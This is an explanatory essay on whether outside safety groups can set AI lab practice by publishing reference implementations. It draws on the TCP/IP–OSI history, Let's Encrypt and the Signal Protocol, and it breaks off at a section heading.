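# Can independent safety groups set AI lab practice by building reference implementations?

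## What a reference implementation is, and what counts as setting practice

A handful of companies, usually called labs, train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they still make most of their own decisions about how to test a model and which safeguards to give it. Outside groups try to influence those decisions by lobbying for laws, publishing criticism and writing guidelines. Some nonprofits, academic teams and public bodies instead build a safety tool and give it away, hoping that the labs will use it regularly and that this will become normal practice. Internet engineers and privacy researchers tried the same approach with large technology companies for decades before AI labs existed, and their results are evidence of whether it can work.

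A reference implementation is working software, or a complete design, that its makers publish so that others can run it, copy it or build to match it. The term comes from technical standards, where it has a narrower meaning. *Conformance Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by Gray, Goldfine and colleagues, defines it as an implementation that conforms to a standard by definition. Such an implementation proves that someone can build what the standard describes, and testers use its output as the expected answer when they check other products. In AI safety, the tool often comes before any standard exists.

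A reference implementation doesn't have to be the best implementation. The reference encoder for MP3 audio usually scores worse in listening tests than another encoder called LAME. CPython, the reference implementation of Python, is also the version most people run.

### Standards, benchmarks, audits and proposals

A written standard lists requirements. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for governing AI through voluntary standards that companies and other interested parties draft together in an open process. They call this a "second-best" approach for a world where ideal governance is unattainable. A company that accepts such a standard still has to build something that meets it, and a reference implementation does part of that work in advance.

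A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In an audit, an outsider examines and judges a company or its model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote external audits of leading AI models and help set standards for them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A policy proposal sets out what a company or legislature should do and leaves them to build whatever that requires.

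These categories sometimes overlap. Benchmark software can be a reference implementation if its makers publish it for labs to run themselves, and an auditor can use the same software. The same is true of an evaluation, meaning a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. A lab could also adopt an outside safety test in full and still release a model with a fault that the test misses. As Gray and colleagues point out, errors in a conformance test prove that a product fails the standard, but a clean result does not prove that it meets the standard.

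### Running code

In the 1970s and 1980s each large computer maker sold its own networking system, and customers who had bought one maker's mainframe had to keep buying its equipment. *Running code at IETF* (2021), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes two efforts that offered an alternative. International standards bodies designed a common system, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in committees that settled disputes by compromise and once put two incompatible technologies into a single standard. Meanwhile DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for an implementation of the internet protocols, TCP/IP, on the Unix operating system. Programmers at Berkeley made the code available at almost no charge.

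Governments mostly backed OSI. Almost every national government opposed the internet protocols as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). Many public agencies agreed to purchasing rules that favoured OSI, but vendors and customers then helped them write excuses for buying the working TCP/IP protocols instead. By the early 1990s the OSI effort had collapsed.

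At a July 1992 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards, David Clark of MIT rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" and declared a belief in "rough consensus and running code". The second phrase became the winning side's slogan, and *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* explains that it captured political values as well as technical ones. It later became an official IETF principle, which Alvestrand (2004), in *IETF Mission Statement*, takes to mean that standards should draw on real experience of building and deploying them.

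One reason engineers would trust a working example over a document is that it shows the thing can be built. Sheffer and Farrel (2016), in *Improving Awareness of Running Code*, an IETF guideline, observe that some features are hard to understand on paper, and that the mere assurance that someone can implement them is useful. A programmer also has to decide details that a document can leave vague, and readers can then find those details in the code. Sheffer and Farrel warn, however, that code should never replace a clear specification. This matters particularly for safety tools, because a company that copies code without a specification may not know which parts the designers thought essential.

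Free code also makes a technology easier to adopt. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) studied why some internet technologies spread and others did not, and concluded that freely available code often matters more than technical merit. Their main example is IPv4, the version of the internet protocol that came into use worldwide. Its competitor IPX arguably had a better initial design, but IPv4 had the free Berkeley code.

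Thaler and Aboba put two other factors above free code. A technology has to meet a real need, and early adopters have to gain something even if nobody follows them. Inter-domain multicast, a method for sending one stream to many networks at once, had open code and an open specification but still failed. Network operators would have had to change their routers, while application developers would have gotten most of the benefit. WEP, an early Wi-Fi encryption method, relied on a proprietary cipher and used it badly. It still spread, because there was no alternative and anyone could switch it on for their own network.

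Both examples suggest problems for builders of safety tools. A lab that runs an outside safety test bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to the public, so its position is closer to that of the multicast operators than that of the Wi-Fi owners. WEP shows that a security measure can be very widely used without being very secure.

The IETF itself stopped making running code a general requirement. It once required at least two independent implementations that worked together before a specification could advance beyond the first stage of its standards track. In 2011 it stopped asking for a formal report documenting those implementations. By August 2021, 79% of its 4,832 standards-track documents were at the first stage, which usually requires no implementation. APNIC describes the formal checking of running code as "largely forgotten IETF mythology". Some working groups have kept their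 own implementation requirements.

### From a tool to a practice

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that launched in 2024, has described the AI version of this strategy in unusual detail. It plans to build open-source tools for analysing AI models and apply them first to models whose parameters anyone can download, so that outsiders can check the analysis. After this public vetting, it intends to work with labs and governments to bring the labs' internal assessments up to the same standard. In a request for funding, Transluce said it aimed to "drive an industry standard for trustworthy oversight".

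*Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay also from Transluce, makes the economic argument that good practices cannot become standard until they are "cheap and replicable". One of its precedents is pasteurised milk. Subsidised depots showed that people would buy it, commercial investment brought the cost down, and pasteurisation eventually became mandatory.

In general terms, the theory is that an outside group builds a tool, a company tries it, the tool becomes routine, and rivals or regulators come to expect it.

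A group can fail to build a reference implementation because it lacks access or money. The Transluce essay acknowledges that labs are reluctant to show outsiders their model weights, training data or logs. A tool tested only on public models may not fit a lab's own systems. Good evaluations are also expensive. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, often spends person-months on a single set of tests.

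A trial can fail because the tool costs more than it seems to be worth. Thaler and Aboba list new hardware, interference with existing operations, retraining, and changes to the business model among the costs. The last is probably the hardest for a safety group to reduce, since a tool that delays a profitable release is expensive however good the code is.

A successful trial may not change practice. Thaler and Aboba describe technologies that devices support but nobody switches on, and others that operators deploy but no application uses. A design has stalled when it works but few of its intended users adopt it. Dilution occurs when a company adopts the design or its name but weakens or drops a protection that the designers thought essential.

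The final step depends on parties that the builders do not control. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that labs may hesitate to agree on safety practices with one another for fear of antitrust law, even where cooperation would be beneficial. An outside tool avoids some of this problem because each lab can adopt it alone, and the relevant US prohibition concerns agreements between competitors. A joint promise to act on the tool's results would carry more legal risk. Felstead sees considerable risk in a contract under which labs would pause certain work whenever one of their models failed a set of tests.

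Regulators could create the expectation instead. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with "standardized protocols and tools reflecting the state-of-the-art", and California's SB 53 creates similar expectations. The Transluce essay points out that such duties are hard to enforce while developers largely choose their own measurements. That leaves room for an outside tool, though the OSI episode suggests that official backing does not guarantee adoption.

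### Grades of adoption

"The lab uses our tool" can mean very different things, from one researcher's experiment to a rule about what the company may release. Four grades separate them:

- Research use. Staff at the company run the tool in experiments or papers, and no product depends on the result.
- Release testing. The company runs the tool on new models around the time of release, and usually reports the results in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards.
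- Default. The tool runs, or the protection applies, unless somebody turns it off.
- Condition on decisions. The company has committed itself to act on the result, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard.

Research use alone doesn't count as setting practice. Release testing begins to count when several labs do it for model after model, because the tool is then on its way to becoming a de facto standard, a design that most of a field follows although no standards body requires it. The strongest claim to setting practice requires that labs use the tool by default or make decisions depend on its results. Even a test that a lab always runs may change nothing, since the lab can publish a bad result and release the model anyway.

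Four questions apply to every case. The first is who uses the design, since a tool may be popular with academics but absent from the companies it was meant for. The second is whether the design is the default, because most people never change a setting and an optional protection reaches few of them. The third is which protection survived, and WEP's history shows why this should be considered separately from the number of users. The fourth is who controls changes. Every shared tool has a steward, the organisation that maintains it and decides what goes into it. A company that keeps its own copy becomes the steward of that copy and can later remove a protection without asking anyone. Thaler and Aboba found that open maintenance mattered little to a technology's initial success, so a tool can spread widely before anybody settles who controls it.

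### Judging cause

Even if a company adopts an outside design and the protection survives, the company might have built the same thing anyway. Even the success of TCP/IP, the standard example of running code, has other explanations. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, stresses that TCP/IP had a head start because it already had users, and people have more reason to join a network that more people use. The historian Andrew Russell has argued that the internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the US Defense Department, according to Andrew Sullivan's summary of Russell's book, quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026). TCP/IP had free code, early users and a single patron at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

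If a company used the outside group's actual code or copied odd details of its design, the group probably had an effect. The effect was probably smaller if the company already had a similar project under way, or if rivals with no contact with the group did the same thing at the same time. The effect can also be partial, since a company that was already going to build something may build it sooner or include a protection it would have left out.

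Selection can also mislead us, because people remember the famous successes and forget the rest. Sheffer and Farrel note that some specifications are published as proposed internet standards and may never be implemented, and few people write histories of those. Thaler and Aboba included failures such as multicast, but they say they limited their sample to what was "sufficient to justify the conclusions". Labs also have more reason to announce a tool they adopted than one they tried and dropped.

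Thaler and Aboba would wait five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure, and most AI safety tools are younger than that. That may be too long for AI, where a tool can become obsolete well before five years.

The nine cases that follow include designs that stalled and designs that companies weakened. Five come from internet security and privacy: Let's Encrypt, which issues free web certificates; the Signal Protocol for encrypting messages; The Update Framework for secure software updates; the browser signals Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control; and DP-3T, a design for contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. The four AI cases are shared software for testing models, capability tests from outside groups, templates for labs' safety policies, and tools or training methods that need access to a model's internals. Nine cases chosen for variety cannot yield a success rate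 and are better suited to showing which step failed and why.

Several of the builders are not nonprofits. Academic researchers led the work on DP-3T and The Update Framework, and the UK government's AI Security Institute created Inspect, one of the testing tools. A government body may have money, access and an implied threat of regulation that a small charity lacks, so its success is weaker evidence of what a charity could do.

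## Let's Encrypt: free automated web certificates

Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit service that gives website owners free security certificates. It opened to the public in December 2015 and has since become the world's largest certificate issuer. Companies that sold certificates later adopted parts of its design, and an industry rule now pushes all of them towards the automation that Let's Encrypt introduced.

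A web certificate is a file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a cryptographic key on the site's server. Browsers need it for HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. The certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real example.com, and the encryption stops anyone on the network from reading or changing the page. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser or operating system comes with a list of trusted authorities, and visitors see a warning if a site's certificate comes from anyone else.

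### The cost of a certificate in 2015

*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes et al., 2019), the founders' own account of the project, compares prices at the five largest commercial certificate authorities. In 2015, a one-year certificate for a single domain name cost $178 on average, ranging from $69 to $399. A wildcard certificate, which covers all of a domain's subdomains, averaged $766. Symantec charged an extra $597 a year for a certificate with a more modern type of key. One authority, StartCom, gave away certificates for non-commercial use but charged to revoke them, which became a problem when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to replace their certificates.

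The work of getting a certificate was often as much of an obstacle as the price. An administrator had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain by hand, pay, and sometimes wait for days. Installing the certificate often took more than an hour, and the whole process had to be repeated every year or so. According to 2013 data that Aas and colleagues cite, administrators had configured only 45% of certificates correctly and renewed about 20% only after they had expired.

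### How ACME issues a certificate

Let's Encrypt replaced this process with a conversation between two programs. The client runs on the website's server, and the other program belongs to the authority. They follow a protocol called ACME, short for Automated Certificate Management Environment. If the owner of example.com wants a certificate, the exchange usually goes like this:

1. The client opens an account by sending the authority a public key. It signs its later messages with the matching private key.
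2. The client orders a certificate for example.com.
3. The authority generates a random token and sends it to the client with a list of challenges, which are different ways of proving control of the domain.
4. The client picks a challenge. In the most common one, it puts the token in a file at a set address on example.com.
5. The client reports that the file is ready, and the authority fetches it over the web. If the right token is there, the client must control the site.
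6. The client sends a formal signing request, and the authority issues the certificate.

To renew, the client orders another certificate. Other authorities offered certificates that lasted a year or more. Let's Encrypt chose 90 days, partly because few people would want to renew by hand that often. Owners who can't use the file method can put the token in the domain's DNS records or configure their server to present it during an encrypted connection. The file method accounted for 86% of the 266 million successful challenges in the 90 days before September 22, 2019.

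A mistake in an automated check can be repeated on a very large scale. In early 2018 Frans Rosén, a security researcher, showed that customers of many shared hosting services could pass one of the original challenges for somebody else's domain. Let's Encrypt immediately disabled the challenge for most providers and later replaced it. The designers had assumed that hosting companies blocked the uploads that made this possible, and they discovered the error only after the system was in public use.

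### The software and the live service

The authority's side of the exchange runs on Boulder, an open-source program. The project wrote it from scratch because existing software was designed for processing applications by hand. Boulder checks challenges, signs certificates and publishes information about certificates that are no longer valid. It has no manual override, so even Let's Encrypt's staff have to request certificates the same way as everyone else.

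The best-known client is Certbot, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit. Certbot fetches a certificate, edits the settings of common web servers so that they use it properly, and undoes the changes if a test fails. Later updates to Certbot can also change those settings. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) describes EFF's preparations for an urgent change of encryption algorithms in December 2026, when Certbot was protecting nearly 50 million domains.

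*A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (2019) tested this approach in a randomised laboratory trial with 31 participants, who each tried both Certbot and the traditional method. In the trial, Certbot improved usability and the security of the result. The trial was small, and it provides little evidence about people whose hosting company handles certificates for them.

Let's Encrypt has no official client, and because the ACME protocol is open, other developers built their own. In December 2018 and January 2019, the Certbot client accounted for about half of the internet addresses requesting certificates but only 16% of the certificates. About half of the domain names came through cPanel, a control panel that many hosting companies use.

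Let's Encrypt had to supply more than code. Anyone could have copied its software, Boulder, and issued certificates with it, but browsers would have rejected them. The project also had to run a live service with protected signing keys, guarded data centres, regular audits and staff on call around the clock, and it needed browsers to trust that service.

### ISRG and the deal with IdenTrust

In 2012 a group at the University of Michigan and EFF was designing a protocol for issuing certificates automatically, while a team at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was planning a free certificate authority. The two groups learned of each other's work and joined forces in May 2013. They formed the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit that would run the service. The founders wanted an organisation with no owners or profit motive so that the public could rely on it for a long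 time.

ISRG was independent but always had close ties to industry. Its early funders included Mozilla, the network equipment maker Cisco and the content delivery company Akamai, and several engineers who built the system worked for Mozilla or Cisco at the time. In 2018 corporate sponsors supplied 83% of its funding. A safety group without a browser maker among its founders might have had a much harder start.

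Even with Mozilla's help, a new certificate authority faced a long wait before people's devices would trust it. Browser and operating system makers first had to accept its root certificate, the one at the top of its chain of trust. Their updated lists of trusted authorities then had to reach devices, which could take years on Android phones. ISRG considered buying an established root instead, for an estimated $1 million to $8 million, and made a few offers but never completed a purchase.

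In October 2014 ISRG reached an agreement with IdenTrust, an existing certificate authority. IdenTrust cross-signed Let's Encrypt's certificate, which means it vouched for Let's Encrypt with its own trusted root. Any browser that trusted IdenTrust would therefore accept a Let's Encrypt certificate immediately. The deal had no precedent, and IdenTrust had little obvious reason to help a newcomer give away certificates. Looking back on the service's first ten years, ISRG (2025) concluded that it could not have launched Let's Encrypt without the deal. The major browser and platform makers had all accepted ISRG's own root by August 2018, almost three years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate.

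DANE, a rival technology published in 2012, was also meant to make authentication free. Site owners would publish their keys in signed records in the domain name system, and browsers would look them up there. By 2019 no major browser supported DANE and almost no web servers used it. Site owners gained nothing from it until browsers supported it, and browser makers had little reason to add support while so few sites used it. Aas and colleagues consider this deadlock DANE's main fault, though they acknowledge others. By contrast, a site owner who installed a Let's Encrypt certificate benefited the same day, which is the kind of early gain that Thaler and Aboba emphasise.

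### Who used it

By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. It had more valid certificates than all other authorities combined, but most belonged to small sites. It served 35% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular sites, 20% of those in the top 100,000 and 5% of those in the top 1,000. Its certificates protected 3.6% of the new encrypted connections made by users of the test version of Firefox.

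Aas and colleagues suggest that large sites preferred other authorities because they wanted certificates that also verify a company's identity. More than 83% of the top 100 sites had one. Let's Encrypt does not offer these certificates, because someone would have to inspect documents and because research has found that users don't notice the difference.

Let's Encrypt reached many small sites through hosting companies. About 200 of them had built it into their services by 2019, and many switched on HTTPS without any action from the customer. Price (2016), in *EFF*, quotes a 2016 EFF review that attributed a sizeable part of that year's HTTPS growth to hosts such as OVH, WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace making it the default. One hosting group, Unified Layer, accounted for 27% of the publicly reachable names on Let's Encrypt certificates. The largest providers that supplied certificates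 to every customer made up 34% of the total, which means many other site owners had chosen the service themselves.

Most sites that adopted Let's Encrypt had not used HTTPS before. Among established sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019, however, 75% of those that ended up with Let's Encrypt had switched from another authority. The paper gives the size of this group as 94,000 sites in its text but about 30,000 in its diagram, which makes the percentage less certain. If it is roughly right, Let's Encrypt mostly saved these sites' owners money and trouble, since they already had encryption.

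The service has since grown far faster than its costs. Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Engineers | Annual budget | Domains served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | $1 million | 300,000 |
| 2018 | 8–9 | $2.6 million | 63 million |
| 2025 | 12 | $4.5 million | 500 million |

The annual cost per domain fell from more than $3 to less than one cent. ISRG's 2025 budget, which also covered other projects, was $6.7 million. That year the number of websites Let's Encrypt served rose from 492 million to 762 million, according to *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025). By late 2025 it was often issuing ten million certificates a day, including renewals. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let's Encrypt as SSL certificate authority* puts its share at 60.5% of all websites.

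### Why HTTPS grew

Let's Encrypt's founders wanted to encrypt the whole web, so the share of page visits that use HTTPS measures their success better than the number of certificates. They usually cite Firefox data but describe the starting point differently. Aas gives 39%, while ISRG's retrospective says the share rose from "below 30%" to about 80% in roughly five years and then levelled off.

The two figures probably refer to different dates. BetaNews' *HTTPS now protects half of all web traffic* (2017) reports a Firefox share of 37.81% in October 2015, just before the service opened, and Willison (2025) dates the 39% to the start of 2016. A figure below 30% must therefore be earlier, perhaps from around November 2014, when the founders announced the project. The worldwide share has about doubled since the public launch. Aas also compares the 39% with over 95% "in many parts of the world",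 which makes the rise look larger because only the 39% is global.

Even a consistent series is approximate, partly because the HTTPS share depends on how people browse. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two people who visit the same search results in the same order. The one who opens each result in a new tab has an HTTPS share of 10%, while the one who keeps pressing the back button has a share of 50%. Also, only 0.7% of ordinary Firefox users had agreed to share their data at the time. The upward trend is more reliable than any single percentage, since Chrome showed it too.

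Let's Encrypt cannot have caused most of this rise directly. People spend much of their time on popular sites, which in 2019 mostly used certificates from other authorities. If Let's Encrypt protected under 4% of Firefox's encrypted connections, its own certificates account for only a small part of an increase of about 40 percentage points. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) similarly found that most page visits used HTTPS because a minority of popular sites supported it.

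Several other things pushed sites toward HTTPS. Large websites began to switch after news of widespread surveillance and tampering. Google made HTTPS a minor factor in its search rankings, and the US government required it on federal websites. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox started warning people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages. According to *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025), browsers also put pressure on site owners by reserving powerful new features for encrypted pages.

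The data on established sites also point to these wider causes. Of 141,000 such sites, the number without HTTPS fell from about 62,000 in 2015 to 20,000 in 2019. Over the same period, the number using certificates from Comodo, a commercial authority, rose from about 18,000 to 32,000. Owners were still choosing Comodo when they could have had a free certificate.

However, Let's Encrypt may have had a large indirect effect. Browser makers can more easily warn people about unencrypted sites when every site owner can fix the problem for free. Aas and colleagues argue that widespread HTTPS made such warnings possible, and Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates* (2020) quotes the organisation crediting both its own ease of use and the browsers' growing demands. Because these changes overlapped and reinforced one another, the trend alone can't show how much each contributed.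 The case for Let's Encrypt is strongest among small sites, where it had a large share and the old price and effort had been hardest to justify. Popular sites would probably have adopted HTTPS without it.

Defaults mattered more than individual users' choices. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million Firefox users had ever turned on a setting that requires HTTPS, and about a third of them turned it off again. A hosting company that turned on certificates for all its customers could protect millions of sites without their owners or visitors choosing anything.

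### The phishing complaint

The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that it helps criminals run phishing sites, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords or money. Aas and colleagues accept that by some measures more than half of phishing sites had HTTPS, many of them with Let's Encrypt certificates. Some critics wanted certificate authorities to refuse dangerous sites.

The founders reply that an authority is badly placed to do this. It can see little of a site's content, which can change much faster than certificates do. Its only sanction is to cut off a whole domain, so a large news site could lose its certificate because one advertisement contained malware. Browsers load the actual page and can block only that page. Let's Encrypt once checked applicants against Google's Safe Browsing service, which identifies harmful sites, but stopped for these reasons.

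This is a reasonable defence, since the basic certificate only ever confirmed control of a domain. It is less reassuring to people who took the browser's padlock symbol as a sign that a site was honest. Browser makers have made that mistake less likely by moving from a positive symbol on HTTPS pages to a warning on pages that don't use HTTPS.

Aas and colleagues are more critical of Let's Encrypt's effect on the security of certificates themselves, calling it indirect. Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any site, so the weakest one determines how safe the system is. An attacker who diverts internet traffic can also pass an automated domain check. In 2019 Let's Encrypt was experimenting with running the check from several places on the internet at once to defend against this. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026)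 explains that the industry's rules now require such checks. Let's Encrypt planned to increase the number of locations it uses from five to seven in November 2026.

### From practice to rule

The IETF published ACME as a formal standard, RFC 8555, in 2019. The protocol changed during the review process. Researchers who analysed it mathematically found weaknesses in how it established identity, and the final version included fixes based on their advice. It also required authentication for requests that had previously needed none.

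Commercial authorities could then offer the same kind of automation without depending on Let's Encrypt. DigiCert, one of the largest, supports ACME for all its certificate types, including those that verify a company's identity (Davidson, 2025, *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*). A commercial authority can therefore adopt the founders' automation and keep charging for certificates.

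Short certificate lifetimes also spread to other authorities. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 86.6% of certificates last between 47 and 100 days and that Let's Encrypt issues about 54% of all certificates, which implies that roughly a third come from other authorities using similar lifetimes. These counts exaggerate the trend somewhat, because shorter-lived certificates are replaced more often.

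In April 2025 the industry made short certificate lifetimes compulsory. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the requirements that authorities must meet. Its members voted to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. An authority will also have to repeat its domain check before issuing another certificate if the last check is more than 10 days old. Davidson expects even the 100-day limit to make manual renewal impractical, so the rule in effect requires automation.

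CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 certificate authorities in favour, none against and five abstentions, one of them from IdenTrust. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. ISRG does not appear among the voters. Apple proposed the change, and Google, Mozilla and the certificate authority Sectigo endorsed it. They argued mainly that the information in a certificate becomes less reliable with age and that the systems for cancelling bad certificates do not work well. They listed better automation as a secondary benefit.

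Let's Encrypt's influence on this vote is plausible but hard to prove. It had shown for almost a decade that hundreds of millions of sites could renew automatically every 90 days, and Google had promoted a 90-day limit before Apple proposed 47 days. But the Forum's first requirements already included a cut in certificate lifetimes from 60 months to 39, so the trend towards shorter lifetimes was older than Let's Encrypt. The browser makers also had power that ISRG lacked, because an authority cannot sell certificates that browsers refuse to accept.

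The new limit is stricter than Let's Encrypt's original practice, and the organisation has to comply with it like everyone else. Its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) cites the Forum's requirements as the reason for Let's Encrypt's own reductions. The organisation's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) says the default will next fall from 90 days to 64 on February 10, 2027. It will fall again to 45 days in 2028.

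## The Signal Protocol: message encryption adopted by large companies

The Signal Protocol encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Open Whisper Systems, a group of at most seven people, built it for its own messaging app and then helped WhatsApp turn it on for more than a billion users. Facebook and Google also used it. Each company decided whether the encryption would be on by default and which information it would cover.

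### End-to-end encryption

Many services encrypt a message on its way to their servers and again on its way to the recipient, but the company can read it in between. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device has the key to decrypt it. The company delivers the message but can't scan the text for advertising or give the police a readable copy.

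Two older tools already encrypted messages, but both had drawbacks. PGP, for email, made people manage their own keys, and anyone who stole a private key could read years of old messages. OTR, which researchers at Berkeley released in 2004 for instant messaging, used new keys for every conversation but required both people to be online at once. *Standardising by running code* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2019) quotes Ian Goldberg, one of OTR's developers, as saying that Open Whisper Systems "basically took OTR protocol" and made it work when the recipient is offline. Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin designed the new protocol for TextSecure, an app that later became Signal.

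### Agreeing on a key with someone who is offline

The protocol relies on Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Alice's phone picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, where g is a number everyone knows and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime. Bob's phone picks b and publishes gᵇ. Each phone then raises the other's published value to the power of its own secret number, so both arrive at gᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ has no practical way to calculate gᵃᵇ. Signal uses a version of this based on elliptic curves.

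Normally both phones would have to be online to swap public values. Signal avoids this by having Bob's phone upload several public keys to the server in advance:

- An identity key, which stays the same for as long as he keeps that installation of the app.
- A signed prekey, which his phone replaces from time to time and signs with the identity key.
- A stock of one-time prekeys, each for starting a single conversation.

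Suppose Alice sends Bob her first message, "Meet at six", while his phone is off.

1. Alice's phone asks the server for Bob's public keys. The server includes one of his one-time prekeys and removes it from the stock.
2. Her phone checks the signature on the signed prekey and creates a temporary key pair of its own.
3. It makes four Diffie–Hellman calculations. One combines her identity key with Bob's signed prekey. The others combine her temporary key with his identity key, his signed prekey and his one-time prekey.
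4. It feeds the four results into a one-way function, which produces a single shared secret.
5. It derives a key from that secret, encrypts "Meet at six", and sends the result along with her public keys and a note of which prekeys it used.
6. The server stores the message until Bob's phone connects. His phone makes the same four calculations from the other side, decrypts the text and deletes the private half of the one-time prekey.

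The identity keys tie the secret to Alice's and Bob's phones. The temporary and one-time keys stop someone who later steals a phone from recreating the secret.

The server could still give Alice a false key for Bob and read their messages. Alice and Bob can rule this out by comparing a code derived from their identity keys. In WhatsApp, they can compare the code's 60 digits or scan it. Ermoshina and Musiani cite usability research in which even highly skilled people failed to do this check correctly.

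### The double ratchet

After the first message, the phones keep changing their keys with a method called the double ratchet. For every message, one of the ratchets puts the phone's chain key through a one-way function to get a key for the next message and a new chain key. The phone then deletes the old keys. This provides forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals the keys on Friday can't run the function backwards to decrypt messages they intercepted on Thursday.

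A thief with the current chain key could calculate the later keys in that chain, so the protocol adds a Diffie–Hellman ratchet. When Bob replies "OK", his phone creates a new key pair, combines it with Alice's latest public key and uses the result to start a new chain. It attaches the new public key to the reply so that Alice's phone can derive the same chain, and her next message includes another new public key. A thief who copied the old keys but no longer has access to either phone will soon be unable to read new messages. The protocol was originally called Axolotl because of this ability to recover, after a salamander that can regrow parts of its body.

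Academic cryptographers examined the design early on and found only minor flaws, according to Ermoshina and Musiani. Signal has since added protection against future quantum computers to both the key agreement and the ratchet.

### From TextSecure to WhatsApp

When Open Whisper Systems announced a partnership with WhatsApp in November 2014, it had worked on the protocol for three years and was using it in its own app. *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (Marlinspike, writing as moxie0, 2014) reported that the two teams had already worked together for half a year. WhatsApp's latest Android app was exchanging billions of encrypted messages a day, though it did not yet encrypt group chats or media.

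The rest took until April 2016, partly because WhatsApp ran on seven platforms, including old Nokia and BlackBerry phones. During the changeover, people with the new app still had to be able to reach people with the old one. An attacker might have exploited this by pretending that a contact's phone could not handle encryption, so once the app detected that a contact's phone supported it, the app would not send that person anything unencrypted. *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) reports that WhatsApp had over a billion monthly users when the work was finished, and they did not have to change any settings.

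The group that did this averaged only 2.3 full-time software developers over the life of the project, according to *Signal Foundation* (moxie0, 2018). These developers also had to maintain Signal's own apps and servers, so WhatsApp's engineers must have done much of the work on WhatsApp's side. Marlinspike praised the company for devoting considerable time to it.

Fortune (2016) noted that no other encrypted messaging app had WhatsApp's reach. Security experts also distrusted the technology in some of the other apps, or objected that Telegram did not encrypt chats end to end by default. Open Whisper Systems had a better reputation, which Fortune considered an important part of WhatsApp's effort.

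### Who wanted it inside WhatsApp

WhatsApp's two founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, backed the project. Acton later recalled meeting Marlinspike in 2013, when they were working together to encrypt the app, and Marlinspike singled him out for thanks in 2014. In the announcement on WhatsApp's blog, *end-to-end encryption*, Koum gave a personal reason: he had grown up in the Soviet Union, and his family had left partly because people there could not speak freely.

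Koum had said much the same two years earlier. BGR's *WhatsApp Cofounder* quotes a post in which he described his family's fear of KGB monitoring. He wrote it to reassure users unhappy that Facebook was buying WhatsApp, so he had a commercial reason to stress privacy.

Peter Sunde, who was developing a rival encrypted app called Heml.is, remembers Koum differently. He told Ermoshina and Musiani, who interviewed him for the chapter *Centralised architectures as informal standards for 'control by design'* in a later book, that WhatsApp had first tried to buy his protocol. He said Koum, WhatsApp's chief executive, thought users did not care about encryption, and that Koum wanted something to answer complaints in the media. "It was just a business thing," Sunde said.

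The chapter also relays Sunde's claim that WhatsApp paid $1 million for the Signal Protocol and then sold itself to Facebook for a higher price because of the encryption. The dates do not support this, because Facebook announced the $19 billion purchase in February 2014, more than two years before WhatsApp finished the encryption. News reports at the time give the date, and *WhatsApp toughens encryption after Apple-FBI row* (2016) confirms the year and the price. Sunde was also a competitor who lost the deal. Still, he could be partly right about the motive, because the founders may have valued privacy and also wanted better publicity after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance.

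If WhatsApp did approach Sunde first, it wanted encryption before it chose Signal. Open Whisper Systems would then deserve credit for the quality of the encryption, and perhaps for the speed of its adoption, but not for WhatsApp's decision to encrypt. It also helped that WhatsApp carried no advertising at the time, so encrypting messages cost it no existing income. A company that earned money from the content of messages would have had to change its business model.

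### Standardising by running code

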